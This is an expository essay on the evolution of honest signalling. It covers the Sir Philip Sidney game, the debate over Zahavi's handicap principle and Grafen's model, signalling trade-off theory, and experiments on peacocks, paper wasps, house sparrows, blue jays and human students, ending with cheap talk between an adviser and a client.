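In the game, a parent has one item of food and a child is needy or healthy. Only the child knows which. Whoever eats the food has a fitness of 1. Without it, the parent's fitness is 1 − *d*, a needy child's is 1 − *a* and a healthy child's is 1 − *b*, where *a* is larger than *b*. Begging lowers the child's fitness by *c*, whether or not the parent responds. Parent and child each value the other's fitness *k* times as much as their own, where *k* is their relatedness, usually one half.

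A healthy child who gets the food by begging gains *b*, pays *c* and counts its parent's sacrifice as a loss of *kd*. A needy child gains *a* instead. If the parent feeds only children who beg, begging is therefore honest when

*b* − *kd* < *c* < *a* − *kd*.

The lower limit equals what a healthy child would gain by lying if begging were free. It doesn't depend on how many children are needy.

Suppose that a parent and child each count the other's gains and losses at half the value of their own (*k* = 0.5). Food gains a needy child 0.8 (*a*) and a healthy child 0.3 (*b*), and giving it up loses the parent 0.2 (*d*). The parent wants to feed a needy child, because half of 0.8 is more than 0.2, but not a healthy one, because half of 0.3 is less than 0.2. The healthy child still wants the food, because it gains 0.3 and counts its parent's loss as only 0.1. Begging has to cost the healthy child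 at least the difference, 0.2, to deter it.

Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, asked whether this honesty is worth the fitness lost to signalling. If half the children in the example are needy and begging lowers a child's fitness by 0.2, the parent averages 1.275 and the child 1.2, with each counting half of the other's fitness. If no child begs and the parent always gives the food away, they average 1.3 and 1.4. Both are better off without honest signals, because the parent wastes less by feeding healthy children than the needy ones lose by begging.

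The same problem arises in a continuous version of the game, in which the fitness of parent and child without the food can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. In this version, costly signalling leaves both worse off than silence whenever their relatedness is below about 0.82. *Maynard Smith revisited* reports simulations in which agents learn to play the game by trial and error. Within a certain range of payoffs, they usually learn to give the food without waiting for a signal.

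Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998), in *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, showed that free signals can be honest in the Sir Philip Sidney game under very general conditions. They also showed that everyone does better with these signals than in the equilibria researchers had studied before, where begging was costly or absent. Free signals can be honest because relatives share some interests and a signal doesn't have to be precise to be honest.

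In the continuous version, with a relatedness of one half and two free messages, "hungry" and "fine", there is an equilibrium in which children say "fine" if their fitness without food would be above 0.93, and "hungry" otherwise. A child at 0.95 would gain only 0.05 from the food. By falsely saying "hungry", it would get food from parents who lose between about 0.02 and 0.27 by giving it up, or 0.14 on average. The child counts half of that loss, 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 it would gain, so lying would leave it worse off.

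No child lies and the messages are free, but the parent doesn't learn much, because "hungry" covers 93% of children, from the desperate to the nearly satisfied. If children could use free messages to report their exact condition, they would go back to exaggerating.

### Small costs and partial honesty

In 2013 Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger proposed another way for cheap signals to be informative, even though some of them are lies. Bergstrom told Quanta Magazine (2013) that proving a strategy is stable does not show whether evolution can reach it. This is a particular problem for costly honesty if both sides would be better off without signals, because a population that starts without them would have to move to a state that is worse for everyone.

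Their alternative is a hybrid equilibrium, a partly honest state in which some healthy children beg and parents answer only some of the begging. The Sir Philip Sidney game shows what determines these proportions. In this example, the payoffs stay the same, but only 10 children in 100 are needy and begging costs 0.1, half of what full honesty requires. A parent who knew nothing about its child would keep the food.

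If no healthy child begged, parents would always give food to a child who begged, so healthy children would start to beg. If every healthy child begged, parents would stop giving. At equilibrium, 40 of the 90 healthy children beg along with the 10 needy ones, so one beggar in five is needy and a parent's expected benefit from giving the food equals the loss.

Parents respond to begging half the time. A healthy child that begs loses 0.1 for an even chance of a net gain of 0.2, so it does equally well by begging or staying silent. A needy child has much more to gain, so it always begs. A child that begs therefore has a 20% chance of being needy, compared with 10% for all children, and a child that stays silent must be healthy.

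If begging cost only 0.02, the same share of healthy children would beg, but parents would answer only a tenth of the begging. In this game, a small cost lets parents respond to the signal but doesn't reduce the number of liars. If begging were free, parents would have to ignore it entirely, or every healthy child would beg.

Partial honesty doesn't necessarily benefit parent and child more than full honesty. In this example, both would do better with fully honest begging at a cost of 0.2, and the parent would do slightly better if no child ever begged. The stronger argument for partial honesty is that populations are more likely to reach it.

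Kane and Zollman tested this with computer simulations in which strategies that do better than average become more common. They generated 1,000 games with random payoffs that allowed fully honest signalling, and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting point led to full honesty. Hybrid equilibria evolved considerably more often in a matching set of games with lower signal costs, especially when the cost was low but not extremely low. These frequencies depend on the randomly chosen payoffs, which need not resemble those animals face.

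The simulations also left out chance, which matters in small populations. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025) simulated individual senders and receivers with random variation. They found that populations could still reach hybrid equilibria and stay there over a range of signal costs.

Kane and Zollman also ran a version in which every child could choose between a cheap signal and one expensive enough to sustain full honesty. Populations were far more likely to end up partly honest with the cheap signal than fully honest with the expensive one.

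## Is the handicap principle refuted or only narrowed?

A single honest signal that costs nothing is enough to refute the claim that all honest signals must be costly. Biologists who accept this still disagree about how much of Zahavi's idea is left. Penn and Számadó want to discard it. Chisausky and colleagues also reject the universal claim, but they worry that the critics have left casual readers with the false impression that costs cannot keep a signal honest.

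The two sides are partly talking about different claims. Both use "handicap principle" for the universal claim and "handicap hypothesis" for something more limited. For Penn and Számadó, the hypothesis is that a signal must be costly, and must reduce survival, to be reliable. For Chisausky and colleagues, it is that some signals are honest because they cost more for senders the receiver does not want, and that honest senders also bear a substantial cost. Honest signals that cost nothing refute the first version but not the second. The second is more useful because it could be true of one animal and false of another.

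### Did Grafen misread his own model?

Biologists accepted the handicap principle largely because of Grafen's 1990 model, so critics have focused on that model. Penn and Számadó object to the conclusions Grafen drew from his equations, not to the idea that males adjust their signals to their condition.

Grafen wrote that only costs enforce honesty, but his equations don't make honest signals costly without his assumption that the worst male incurs no cost. Penn and Számadó grant that this assumption may be realistic. They rightly object, though, that Grafen presented a consequence of it as a general law of honest signalling.

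It is harder to judge whether Zahavi was wrong to speak of waste. What an honest male gives up to signal is wasted in the sense that he could keep it if females could see his quality directly. But they can't, and signalling less would lower his fitness.

Penn and Számadó compare the male's signal with the options he actually has, and call it an efficient investment. Fromhage and his co-author Jonathan Henshaw add that competition often leaves a whole population worse off, as when trees grow tall to outdo their neighbours. Both descriptions are true, so this part of the disagreement is about what "waste" means.

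Grafen also wrote that the signal is selected "because it reduces the fitness of its bearer". Taken literally, this is impossible, and he corrected it in the next sentence by explaining that the signal reduces one component of fitness but raises another by more. According to Penn and Számadó, the uncorrected version persuaded Dawkins.

They see no difference between Grafen's model and the idea in Zahavi's 1977 reply to his critics, that each male grows only as large an ornament as he can bear. They consider that idea sound, but deny that it is a handicap hypothesis. Grafen thought Zahavi had mainly meant this idea all along. Zahavi never agreed, and the Zahavis' 1997 book gives Grafen's papers a single sentence. Whether Grafen vindicated Zahavi therefore depends on which of Zahavi's ideas should be called the handicap principle, and no observation of animals could settle that.

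One objection goes beyond terminology. In 1976 Maynard Smith asked whether good genes make up for the handicap that sons inherit with them. Grafen's companion paper on genetics did not settle this, because in its model a male's quality comes from his environment and females gain by having more offspring, not better ones. Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson later built a model in which females benefit from a male's survival prospects. Penn and Számadó report that it had an honest equilibrium only if females did not bear the cost of the males' advertising. This is a problem for applying the handicap principle to peacocks, but not to prey that signal to predators, because a predator inherits nothing from its prey.

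### Trade-offs in place of costs

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues propose replacing the handicap principle with signalling trade-off theory. In a trade-off, one quantity cannot rise without another falling. A cost is only one quantity, so knowing that a signal has a cost does not tell us whether a sender would gain by signalling more. Two benefits can also trade off against each other, as in Grafen's model, where fitness is mating success multiplied by survival and a stronger signal raises mating success but lowers survival.

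The theory holds that signals are honest when senders of different quality face different trade-offs, because each then does best with a different signal and receivers can tell them apart. If all senders face the same trade-off, they do best with the same signal, and receivers learn nothing from it. For example, an edible butterfly can copy the wing pattern of a toxic species if growing the pattern has the same consequences for both. The trade-off can also disappear, as when a male is about to die. He has little future survival to protect, so he may signal more strongly than his condition would otherwise justify.

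The theory improves on Zahavi's account by addressing deceit, since Zahavi asserted that signals should be immune to cheating. It also makes the unusual prediction that dishonest signals are just as costly as honest ones.

Számadó and colleagues insist that their theory is not "merely a semantic quibble", and they are right that a cost and a trade-off are different things. But Chisausky and colleagues don't rely on cost alone either. In their account, each sender strengthens its signal until the added cost equals the added benefit, and signalling is honest if senders of different quality stop at different points. This is nearly the same condition that Számadó and colleagues propose.

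The evidence that Számadó and colleagues cite does not distinguish between the two accounts. In their laboratory game with students, honesty depended on how the trade-offs differed, not on the costs honest players incurred. That result counts against Zahavi's universal claim, but Chisausky and colleagues would have predicted it too. The prediction that a trade-off lies behind every honest signal where interests conflict is also fairly safe, because if a stronger signal had no drawback, every sender able to send it would do so.

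### Do better senders get more for what they pay?

The two sides do disagree about one mathematical claim. Számadó and colleagues write that high-quality senders enjoy "a more favourable exchange rate" between investment and fitness. Several earlier theorists had said something similar. Chisausky and colleagues answer with a counterexample.

Their illustration is a hungry chick that benefits greatly from food but is so weak that begging is hard for it. The parent wants to feed this chick more than a well-fed one. If *x* is the strength of begging, the benefits and costs are:

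- hungry chick: benefit 4 ln(0.9*x* + 1) − 0.14*x*, cost 3 ln(*x* + 1)
- well-fed chick: benefit 0.9 ln(15*x* + 1), cost *x*/3

Each chick does best where the slopes of its two curves are equal. For the well-fed chick this means 13.5/(15*x* + 1) = 1/3, so *x* is 2.63. For the hungry chick, 3.6/(0.9*x* + 1) − 0.14 = 3/(*x* + 1), so *x* is 5.68. The chicks beg at different strengths, so the parent can tell which one is hungry. The table shows what each chick ends up with and what it would get if it copied the other.

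| Chick | Begging | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, honest | 5.68 | 6.44 | 5.70 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Hungry, copying | 2.63 | 4.49 | 3.87 | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| Well-fed, honest | 2.63 | 3.33 | 0.88 | 2.45 | 3.80 |
| Well-fed, copying | 5.68 | 4.01 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The hungry chick bears more than six times the cost that the well-fed chick does and gets less than a third of the net benefit. It is less efficient by both measures in the table, yet neither chick gains by copying the other.

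The counterexample refutes the claim about exchange rates when it refers to totals, but the claim still holds for the extra begging alone. Increasing begging from 2.63 to 5.68 brings the hungry chick a benefit of 1.95 for an extra cost of 1.82, whereas it would bring the well-fed chick only 0.68 for an extra cost of 1.01. Some such difference must exist in any honest equilibrium, because otherwise one of the chicks would switch to the other's level of begging.

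Most models also assume that, for any given signal, the receiver's preferred sender has no higher cost than other senders and at least as large a benefit. Chisausky and colleagues show that this sender must then have the larger net benefit at equilibrium. But its benefit per unit of cost can still be lower, because the other sender's cost may be close to zero. In Grafen's model the worst male's cost is zero, so no other male can have a higher ratio of benefit to cost.

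No one has measured these curves in a real chick. But the example shows that a researcher who compared only the total costs and benefits of two senders could easily misjudge what keeps them honest.

### Signals that seem impossible to fake

Some signals appear to be honest because of physics. A spider may shake its web to show a rival how heavy it is, but it can't shake the web like a heavier spider. Biologists call such a signal an index, because it is physically or logically tied to what it indicates and so cannot be faked. If every spider shakes as hard as it can, the shaking reveals the spider's weight without any special cost to keep the signal honest.

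Few indices are as secure as they look. The pitch of a red deer stag's roar depends on the length of his neck, which is correlated with body size and therefore with fighting ability. Chisausky and colleagues point out that a stag could in principle evolve a longer neck without becoming a better fighter. If stags don't, it is probably because the harm from such a neck would outweigh the benefit of a deeper roar. In that case, the cost of faking keeps the roar honest. A true index has to display the very quality that the receiver cares about. A difficult dance is an index of a bird's agility, but not of its skill at finding food, even if agile birds usually find more.

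Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman argue in *The handicap principle is an artifact* (2015) that the sharp division between indices, which can't be faked, and signals that can comes from the models biologists happen to use. Without that division, they conclude, cost is only one of several things that prevent deception, and probably not the most important.

In 2014, Jay Biernaskie, Alan Grafen and Jennifer Perry argued that costly signalling theory explains why honesty evolves, while a physical constraint is one mechanism that achieves it. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó and colleagues accept their point about mechanisms but do not accept that costly signalling is the evolutionary explanation. Both groups agree that calling a signal unfakable does not explain why animals have not evolved a way round the constraint.

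An index-like signal may begin as a trait with another use. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) predicts honest signals wherever better individuals would have more of a trait even if it conveyed no information. The long outer tail feathers of barn swallows may be such a trait. Chisausky and colleagues note that the best tail length for flight is greater in better males, and that real tails are longer than is best for flight.

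Signalling theory predicts that tails will be longer than is best for flight. Growing a tail slightly past that length does almost no harm, so any gain with females makes it worthwhile. Suppose that each extra millimetre gains a male 0.2 units of fitness through females, and that a tail *d* millimetres too long for flight loses him 0.1*d*². He does best with a tail 1 millimetre too long, which loses him 0.1 units. If the loss is 10*d*² instead, he does best with a tail a hundredth of a millimetre too long, which loses him 0.001 units. His tail then looks like an index, although only fitness gains and losses determine its length.

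The swallow also helps explain why one side calls honest signals beneficial while the other calls them costly. A male may be better off with his long tail than with no tail feathers at all, but slightly worse off than with the best length for flight. Számadó and colleagues measure from a fixed zero when they prove that an honest signal can have a negative cost. But in their formula, whenever the sender wants more than the receiver would give, a slightly weaker signal would leave the sender better off if the receiver responded in the same way. So where costs vary smoothly and interests conflict, an honest sender always gives up something, however little. This surviving part of Zahavi's claim does not extend to games with only two signals, or to costs that begin abruptly at the point of dishonesty.

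### Why better males might signal more

Honest signalling might be possible only when costs and benefits happen to have the right shapes. Fromhage and Henshaw's balance model gives a reason to expect suitable shapes in sexual signals. In the model, each male has a budget of resources, which is his quality, and divides it between signalling and survival. His fitness is his mating success multiplied by his survival.

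If fitness is the product of its components, a 1% rise in either one raises fitness by 1%. A male who already survives well gains proportionally less from another unit of survival, so he does better to spend some of any extra resources on his signal. Fromhage and Henshaw compare this to enlarging a rectangle. If its length and width are equally hard to extend, extending the shorter side adds more area.

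In one of their examples, investing *u* in signalling gives a mating success of 1.5*u* − 0.7*u*², each unit invested in survival adds one unit of survival, and fitness is the product of the two. A male with a budget of 1 does best to invest 0.43 in his signal, and a male with a budget of 2 does best to invest 0.69, so the stronger signal reveals the larger budget. If fitness were the sum of mating success and survival, both males would invest 0.36 and females could not tell them apart.

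An extra eyespot may use up the same amount of resources in every peacock, but it takes a larger share of a poor male's budget, so the model doesn't need a special penalty for poor males. The male with the larger budget also invests more in survival (1.31 against 0.57), so strong signallers may live longer even though signalling uses up resources that could have prolonged their lives.

Honesty can fail in this model if the returns on investing in survival accelerate steeply enough. The best males then do better to put their extra resources into living longer, and their signals shrink. Fromhage and Henshaw think such acceleration is unlikely for the chance of surviving to breed, which cannot exceed 1, but they see less reason to rule it out for the length of a breeding life. They suggest measuring how lifespan responds to investment in survival. Their model leaves out the evolution of female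 preferences and lets each male divide his budget only once.

Fromhage and Henshaw want biologists to speak of balanced investments instead of handicaps. Yet males in their model do reduce their chances of survival by signalling, and a low-quality male who copied a high-quality male's signal would lose more than he gained. Someone who uses "handicap" as Chisausky and colleagues do could reasonably apply the word here.

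### What an experiment would have to measure

The factual dispute is whether costs of this kind keep any real signals honest, and how often. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023), in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, call further experiments on the handicap hypothesis futile because they believe there is no valid model of it to test. That conclusion follows only from their definition of the hypothesis. Under the narrower definition, Grafen's model is a model of the hypothesis, and Chisausky and colleagues want researchers to find out which animals it fits.

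Finding a signal that is both honest and costly would not show that the cost keeps it honest, since the two might be unrelated. The energy a signal uses is also a poor guide to its cost, because the animal may have more offspring as a result of signalling. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a study of cooperative fish, argues that researchers instead have to make animals send unreliable signals and measure what cheating costs them.

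For an ornament, this would mean giving poor males the ornaments of good males, then comparing what they lose in survival with what they gain in matings. If they gain more than they lose, costs do not keep the ornament honest. If they lose more, researchers would still need to measure how much survival good males lose by having their ornament instead of the one that would suit them best if no female saw it. A large loss would support the handicap hypothesis for that species, and a negligible one would make the ornament a cheap honest signal.

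To support Zahavi's claim that selection favours waste, researchers would have to find animals that keep a signal that is costly for honest senders when a less costly one would be just as informative and just as unprofitable to fake. Penn and Számadó know of no such case.

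## What do experiments on animals and people show about signal costs?

Most research on signal costs has measured the costs to honest senders. According to Penn and Számadó, researchers have often measured the energy that signals use, but very few have tested Grafen's model. Such measurements can show that an ornament is less costly than Zahavi supposed, but not what keeps it honest. A better test is to alter an animal's signal and count the offspring it gains or loses over its lifetime, though this is much harder than measuring energy.

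### Trains, tails and begging calls

*Peacock's train is not such a drag* (University of Leeds, 2014) describes how Graham Askew, a biologist at the university, tested Zahavi's assumption that a long train hinders escape. He filmed five peacocks taking off in full plumage, clipped off their trains, which the birds moult anyway after the breeding season, and filmed them again. A train weighs about 300 grams and can be more than 1.5 metres long, yet the birds put about the same power into their first two wing beats with it as without it. In a wind tunnel the train doubled the drag, but a peacock uses only a tiny part of its take-off power to overcome drag.

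Askew tested only five birds, so he could have missed a small effect. He told Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, that any effect on take-off must be subtle and that he had looked at only one aspect of a peacock's life. The train may still make the bird less stable in flight or worse at running. Growing it also takes about 3% of a male's daily energy budget.

Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016), in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, put peacocks on a treadmill inside a transparent box and calculated their energy use from the oxygen they consumed and the carbon dioxide they produced. They tested ten birds in May, when the birds had full trains, and nine of them again in November, when the trains had only begun to grow back. At a walking speed of 0.75 metres per second, the birds' energy use above resting was 5.7 joules per kilogram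 per metre with full trains and 6.7 in November, according to the researchers' fitted curves.

This doesn't mean that a train makes walking easier. A peacock's hormones and muscles may change with the seasons, and a bird in breeding condition might use even less energy to walk without its train. Askew avoided this problem by comparing the same birds before and after clipping. But if peacocks grow extra muscle to carry their trains, his comparison would leave out the energy needed to grow it.

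Predators could impose a cost that neither experiment measured. *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers*, a study of how mammalian predators see plumage, reviewed earlier research on predation and found no evidence that full trains put peacocks at greater risk. In one region, leopards killed far fewer peafowl than the birds' numbers would suggest. The danger is greatest in the first year, long before males grow a full train. In one feral population, the adult males that predators killed tended to have relatively small trains and low mating success.

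The result from the feral population could mean that the train is harmless, but it also fits Grafen's model, in which males with larger ornaments can still survive better because they are higher-quality males.

Studies of begging chicks have a similar limitation. Penn and Számadó cite John McCarty's 1996 work on the energy that nestling songbirds spend on begging as evidence against the assumption that signals are very costly to produce. But a chick that uses little energy to beg could still run a serious risk of attracting predators.

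In an experiment published in 1982, Malte Andersson shortened the tails of some male widowbirds, an African species with very long tails, and lengthened those of others. Females preferred the males with lengthened tails. Számadó and colleagues argue in *A general signalling theory* that this result directly contradicts the handicap principle, because the long tail proved to be a beneficial investment rather than a waste.

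But Grafen's model also predicts that a male with an artificially long tail will attract more females, because they will overrate him. According to the model, males don't grow such tails because the tails would reduce their survival too much, and females' preference for long tails can't show whether that is true. In 2005 Sarah Pryke and Staffan Andersson reported that lengthened tails had energetic costs for males of a related species, the red-collared widowbird. This evidence is closer to what the hypothesis requires, but energy use alone doesn't show whether a male with a false tail would lose more offspring by dying early than he would gain by attracting females.

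This evidence counts against Zahavi's universal claim and weakens his best-known example. Számadó and colleagues consider it sufficient to reject the handicap hypothesis, but it is too limited to reject the narrower claim that costs of this kind keep some signals honest. None of these studies compared what a faker loses over its lifetime with what it gains.

### False badges

Badges of status are markings that seem to indicate fighting ability, such as the sparrow's bib. If punishment keeps these markings honest even though they are easy to produce, animals with false badges should be attacked more.

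Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, tested this with female *Polistes dominulus* wasps. Black facial patterns strongly predicted the wasps' body size and dominance. Milius reports in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, a news article on the study, that high-ranking wasps have more spots with wavier edges. Tibbetts used model-aeroplane paint to make some wasps' patterns more or less broken up, and painted others without changing their natural spots to check whether paint alone made a difference.

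The researchers then staged contests between pairs of wasps that did not know each other. Dominant wasps were considerably more aggressive toward subordinates whose facial pattern had been altered with paint than toward painted subordinates whose pattern had not changed. Wasps with accurate faces avoid this extra aggression, so faking a badge can be costly even when an honest badge costs little.

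In a later experiment, Tibbetts altered some wasps' fighting behaviour as well as their faces. Rivals were most aggressive towards wasps that looked strong but acted weak. They showed little overt aggression towards wasps that looked weak but acted strong, but refused to submit to them. Wasps that both looked and acted stronger than before had neither problem. Rivals therefore seem to react to a mismatch between face and behaviour, so a weak wasp that looked strong could avoid this reaction only by fighting like a strong one.

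These experiments come closer to a proper test than measurements of energy use, because they show what happens to an animal that fakes a signal. But they measured aggression and submission, not number of offspring, and the result may not hold in every population. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* compared six populations and found that the wasps' patterns differed substantially between them and were correlated with body size, temperature and infection by a parasite.

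The best-known badge of status is the black bib of the male house sparrow. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 published studies with six unpublished datasets to test whether males with larger bibs rank higher. The average correlation was only about 0.2, with a plausible range from roughly zero to just over 0.4. A correlation of 0.2 means bib size accounts for about 4% of the variation in rank.

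The published studies had been misleading. On average they showed a medium-sized effect, while the unpublished data showed essentially none. Even among published studies, the effect shrank over the years until it was indistinguishable from zero. Most of these studies had fewer than 45 males, whereas the largest unpublished data set covered 172 wild males on the British island of Lundy. Some researchers had never used their data to test the relationship, so they had not necessarily suppressed unwelcome results.

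The meta-analysis did not examine what happens to sparrows with false bibs. But if bib size hardly predicts rank, there is little honesty for punishment to explain. The sparrow is therefore a weak example of a badge that is easy to produce and kept honest by other birds, although this does not affect the mathematics of such badges. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues add that several studies have questioned whether the wasps' badge exists.

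### Blue jays that paid to signal

It is hard to change what a natural signal costs an animal. In *Why not lie?* (2014), Polnaszek and Stephens avoided this problem by training pairs of blue jays to play a signalling game. Számadó and Penn describe the set-up in their critique of the experiment, *Why does costly signalling evolve?* (2015).

The birds sat in adjacent cages. In each round, a light that only the sender could see showed whether the state was "true" or "false". The sender hopped onto one of two perches, and the receiver then chose a perch on the same side or the opposite side. The receiver earned food if its response matched the state. In one version of the game, the sender earned food whenever the receiver did. In the other, the sender did better if the receiver responded as if the state were "true", even when it was false. To vary the cost of signalling, the researchers made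 the sender fly back and forth a number of times before it could use the signalling perch.

When the birds' interests coincided, senders were consistently honest regardless of signal cost. When their interests conflicted, senders often lied if the signal cost was low, and lied much less if it was high. Receivers followed the signals more often when the signals were reliable.

As in the Sir Philip Sidney game, a signal costs liars and honest senders the same, but honest senders gain more from the response. For instance, if the response is worth 1 to an honest sender and 0.6 to a liar, a cost of 0.8 deters lying but not honest signalling.

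Polnaszek and Stephens interpreted the result as support for the handicap principle. Számadó and Penn admired the experiment but rejected this interpretation. They pointed out that birds with shared interests did not need costs to be honest, which contradicts the claim that every honest signal has to be costly. Zahavi also assumed that receivers must be able to perceive the cost, but the receiving jays could not see the flights.

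Their strongest point is that the birds signalling honestly in the true state had to fly only because the experimenters required the same amount of flying in both states. If the experimenters had required it only of senders in the false state, lying would have been just as unprofitable and honest signals would have required no flying. The jays therefore show that making lies more costly can reduce lying, but not that honest signals must be costly.

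Számadó and Penn are less convincing when they argue that the flights are more like an unfakable index. A jay in the false state could fake the signal by making the required flights, and jays often did so when the cost was low. At a higher cost they could still lie, but they did so less often because lying was less worthwhile.

Számadó and Penn also doubt how much trained birds can reveal about evolution. Hopping onto a perch may not be a signal among wild jays, and the birds were learning to earn food pellets, not evolving to leave more offspring. The experiment shows that existing costs can keep a signal honest, but it doesn't explain why such costs would evolve. Polnaszek and Stephens (2015), in *Why are signals reliable?*, took the more moderate position that costs can be necessary for honesty, but not in all circumstances.

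### Students who could be paid to signal

In experiments with people, researchers can set the costs for honest senders and fakers separately. Számadó and colleagues did this in the Budapest game reported in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, which 196 students played in 12 sessions in 2018 and early 2019. Each session covered three of the nine treatments, with 20 rounds of each.

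In every round, a computer put the students into groups of two senders and two receivers, and made half of all senders high types and half low types. To avoid loaded words, the instructions called senders "blue" or "yellow", and the signals were pairs of typed symbols such as a circle and two slashes. A sender saw what each symbol would cost and chose one. A receiver who saw only the symbol then decided whether to give the sender the prize. Senders earned 1,200 forints if they got the prize, and receivers earned the same amount for giving it to a high type or refusing it to a low type. The players learned the sender's type afterwards. Roles changed from round to round, and each student took home 1,000 forints plus the earnings from one randomly chosen round.

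The nine treatments combined three price differences between the signals with three prices for an honest strong signal. The strong signal cost either no more than the weak one, 1,500 forints more for both types, or 1,500 more for low types but only 200 more for high types. In each case, high types either received 100 forints for sending the strong signal, sent it for free, or paid 100.

The honesty condition holds only when the extra cost is 1,500 for low types and 200 for high types. If honesty depended on what honest senders pay, signals should instead be honest when high types pay 100. The table gives the results by price difference and then by what high types paid for the strong signal. Senders are honest when high types send the strong signal and low types send the weak one. Receivers follow the signal when they reward a strong one or refuse a weak one. Random choices would give 50%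 in each column.

| Treatments | Honest signals | Receivers followed the signal | Correct decisions about the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost for either type | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 extra for both types | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 extra for low types, 200 for high types | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| High types receive 100 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| High types pay nothing | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| High types pay 100 | 60% | 57% | 52% |

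The price difference clearly affected all three measures, but the amount honest senders paid had no statistically significant effect on any of them. Signals could be honest even when high types were paid to send them. Receivers made better decisions than chance only when the strong signal was much more expensive for low types than for high types.

In two of the three price conditions, a low type had to pay 1,500 forints to fake the strong signal. Between those two, signals were much more honest when high types could send the strong signal for 200 extra. Making lies expensive is therefore not enough to keep signals honest if telling the truth is just as expensive.

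The experiment is a weaker test of whether the price for honest senders matters, because that price varied by only 200 forints, from a payment of 100 to a charge of 100, while the prize was worth 1,200. Still, the handicap principle implies that honesty should break down when the honest signal becomes free or profitable, but it didn't break down here.

### Why the students were not fully honest

Even under the most favourable prices, receivers were right only 58% of the time. That is about what you'd expect if 71% of signals were honest and receivers followed 66% of them, since mistakes by either side can send the prize to the wrong person.

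The incentives in this condition were strong enough to favour honest signalling. Receivers gave the prize to 80% of those who sent the strong signal and to 36% of those who sent the weak one. Sending the strong signal therefore improved a sender's chances by an amount worth about 530 forints. It cost a high type an extra 200 forints and would have cost a low type an extra 1,500.

The students gradually learned this. By the last rounds, about 65% of high types sent the strong signal, while more than 90% of low types sent the weak one. A strong signal then came from a high type nearly nine times out of ten. Számadó and colleagues suggest that more rounds might have brought the students closer to full honesty, especially, and somewhat counterintuitively, in the treatments where a signal earned money. They also suspect that some people are more inclined to tell the truth than others.

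Students also tried to communicate where theory predicted they would not. When the strong signal cost both types 1,500 extra, nobody should have sent it to win a prize of 1,200, yet high types sent it more often than low types. Switching roles may have encouraged this, because students who signalled honestly as senders would benefit from honest signals as receivers. A general preference for telling the truth could have had the same effect.

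When both signals cost the same, groups developed their own conventions, with high types favouring one symbol in half of the groups and the other symbol in the rest. These opposite preferences largely cancel out in the overall figure of 49%, which therefore understates how much the symbols meant within a group. The conventions were too weak for receivers to do better than chance overall, although their decisions improved over the rounds.

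Partial honesty can also be an equilibrium, as in the hybrid equilibria that Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger proposed. Hannah Rubin, Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor and Huttegger looked for one in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Senders and receivers had conflicting interests, except in a control condition where their interests were aligned and signals could be fully informative. According to Számadó and colleagues, partly informative communication developed despite the conflict, but the experiment did not separate the effect of honest signals' cost from the effect of the trade-offs senders faced.

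Players can send partly honest signals without having reached a hybrid equilibrium, as the Budapest students did while learning a game with a fully honest equilibrium. In a hybrid equilibrium, the misleading signals come from low types who send the strong signal. Few low types did this in Budapest, and most of the misleading signals came from high types who failed to send the strong signal.

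## Why is human speech believed when words cost almost nothing?

People routinely act on what others tell them, even though speakers often want things that listeners would refuse if they knew the truth. Saying "I can drive" also takes about as much effort as saying "I can't drive", apart from any extra mental effort that lying takes. Under these conditions, one would expect words to become uninformative, as application letters nearly did on Freelancer.com.

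The biologist Michael Beecher has argued that a language can develop only in a species whose members have almost no conflicts of interest. Wacewicz (2021), in *Why Are no Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, replied that people have plenty of conflicts and undoubtedly had them when language evolved. Wacewicz finds it puzzling that people still communicate as if their interests were aligned, and trust messages by default. Penn and Számadó (2021), in another reply with the same title, add that language can work without being completely reliable.

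### How far shared interests go

Even partly shared interests can make free messages believable. Suppose a client asks an adviser what percentage of their savings to put into the stock market. Only the adviser knows the right percentage, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The adviser earns a commission and wants the client to invest 5 percentage points more than the right percentage. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the percentage invested and the percentage they want. On a scale from 0 to 1, the adviser's bias, *b*, is 0.05.

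The client can't rely on exact figures. If the client took them at face value, an adviser who knew the right figure was 40% would say 45%. If the client learned to subtract 5 points, the adviser would say 50%, and so on without end.

Vaguer advice can be honest. Suppose the adviser says "a little" when the right figure is below 13%, "some" when it is between 13% and 47%, and "a lot" when it is higher. The client invests the middle of the range, which is 7%, 30% or 73%. An adviser who knows that the right figure is 40% would like the client to invest 45%. The honest answer, "some", leads to 30%, 15 points less than the adviser wants. "A lot" would lead to 73%, 28 points more than the adviser wants, so the adviser does better by being honest.

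To find the cut-offs, call them *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on. An adviser whose information falls exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the messages on either side of it. The amount this adviser wants, *tᵢ* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the client's two responses, which means that

*tᵢ*₊₁ − *tᵢ* = (*tᵢ* − *tᵢ*₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each range has to be 4*b*, or 0.2, longer than the one below it. Three ranges fit if their lengths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. A fourth would not fit, because even if the lowest range had no length, the other three would add up to 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long. With a bias of 0.25, the second range would have to be longer than the first by the whole length of the scale, so the client can learn nothing from any message.

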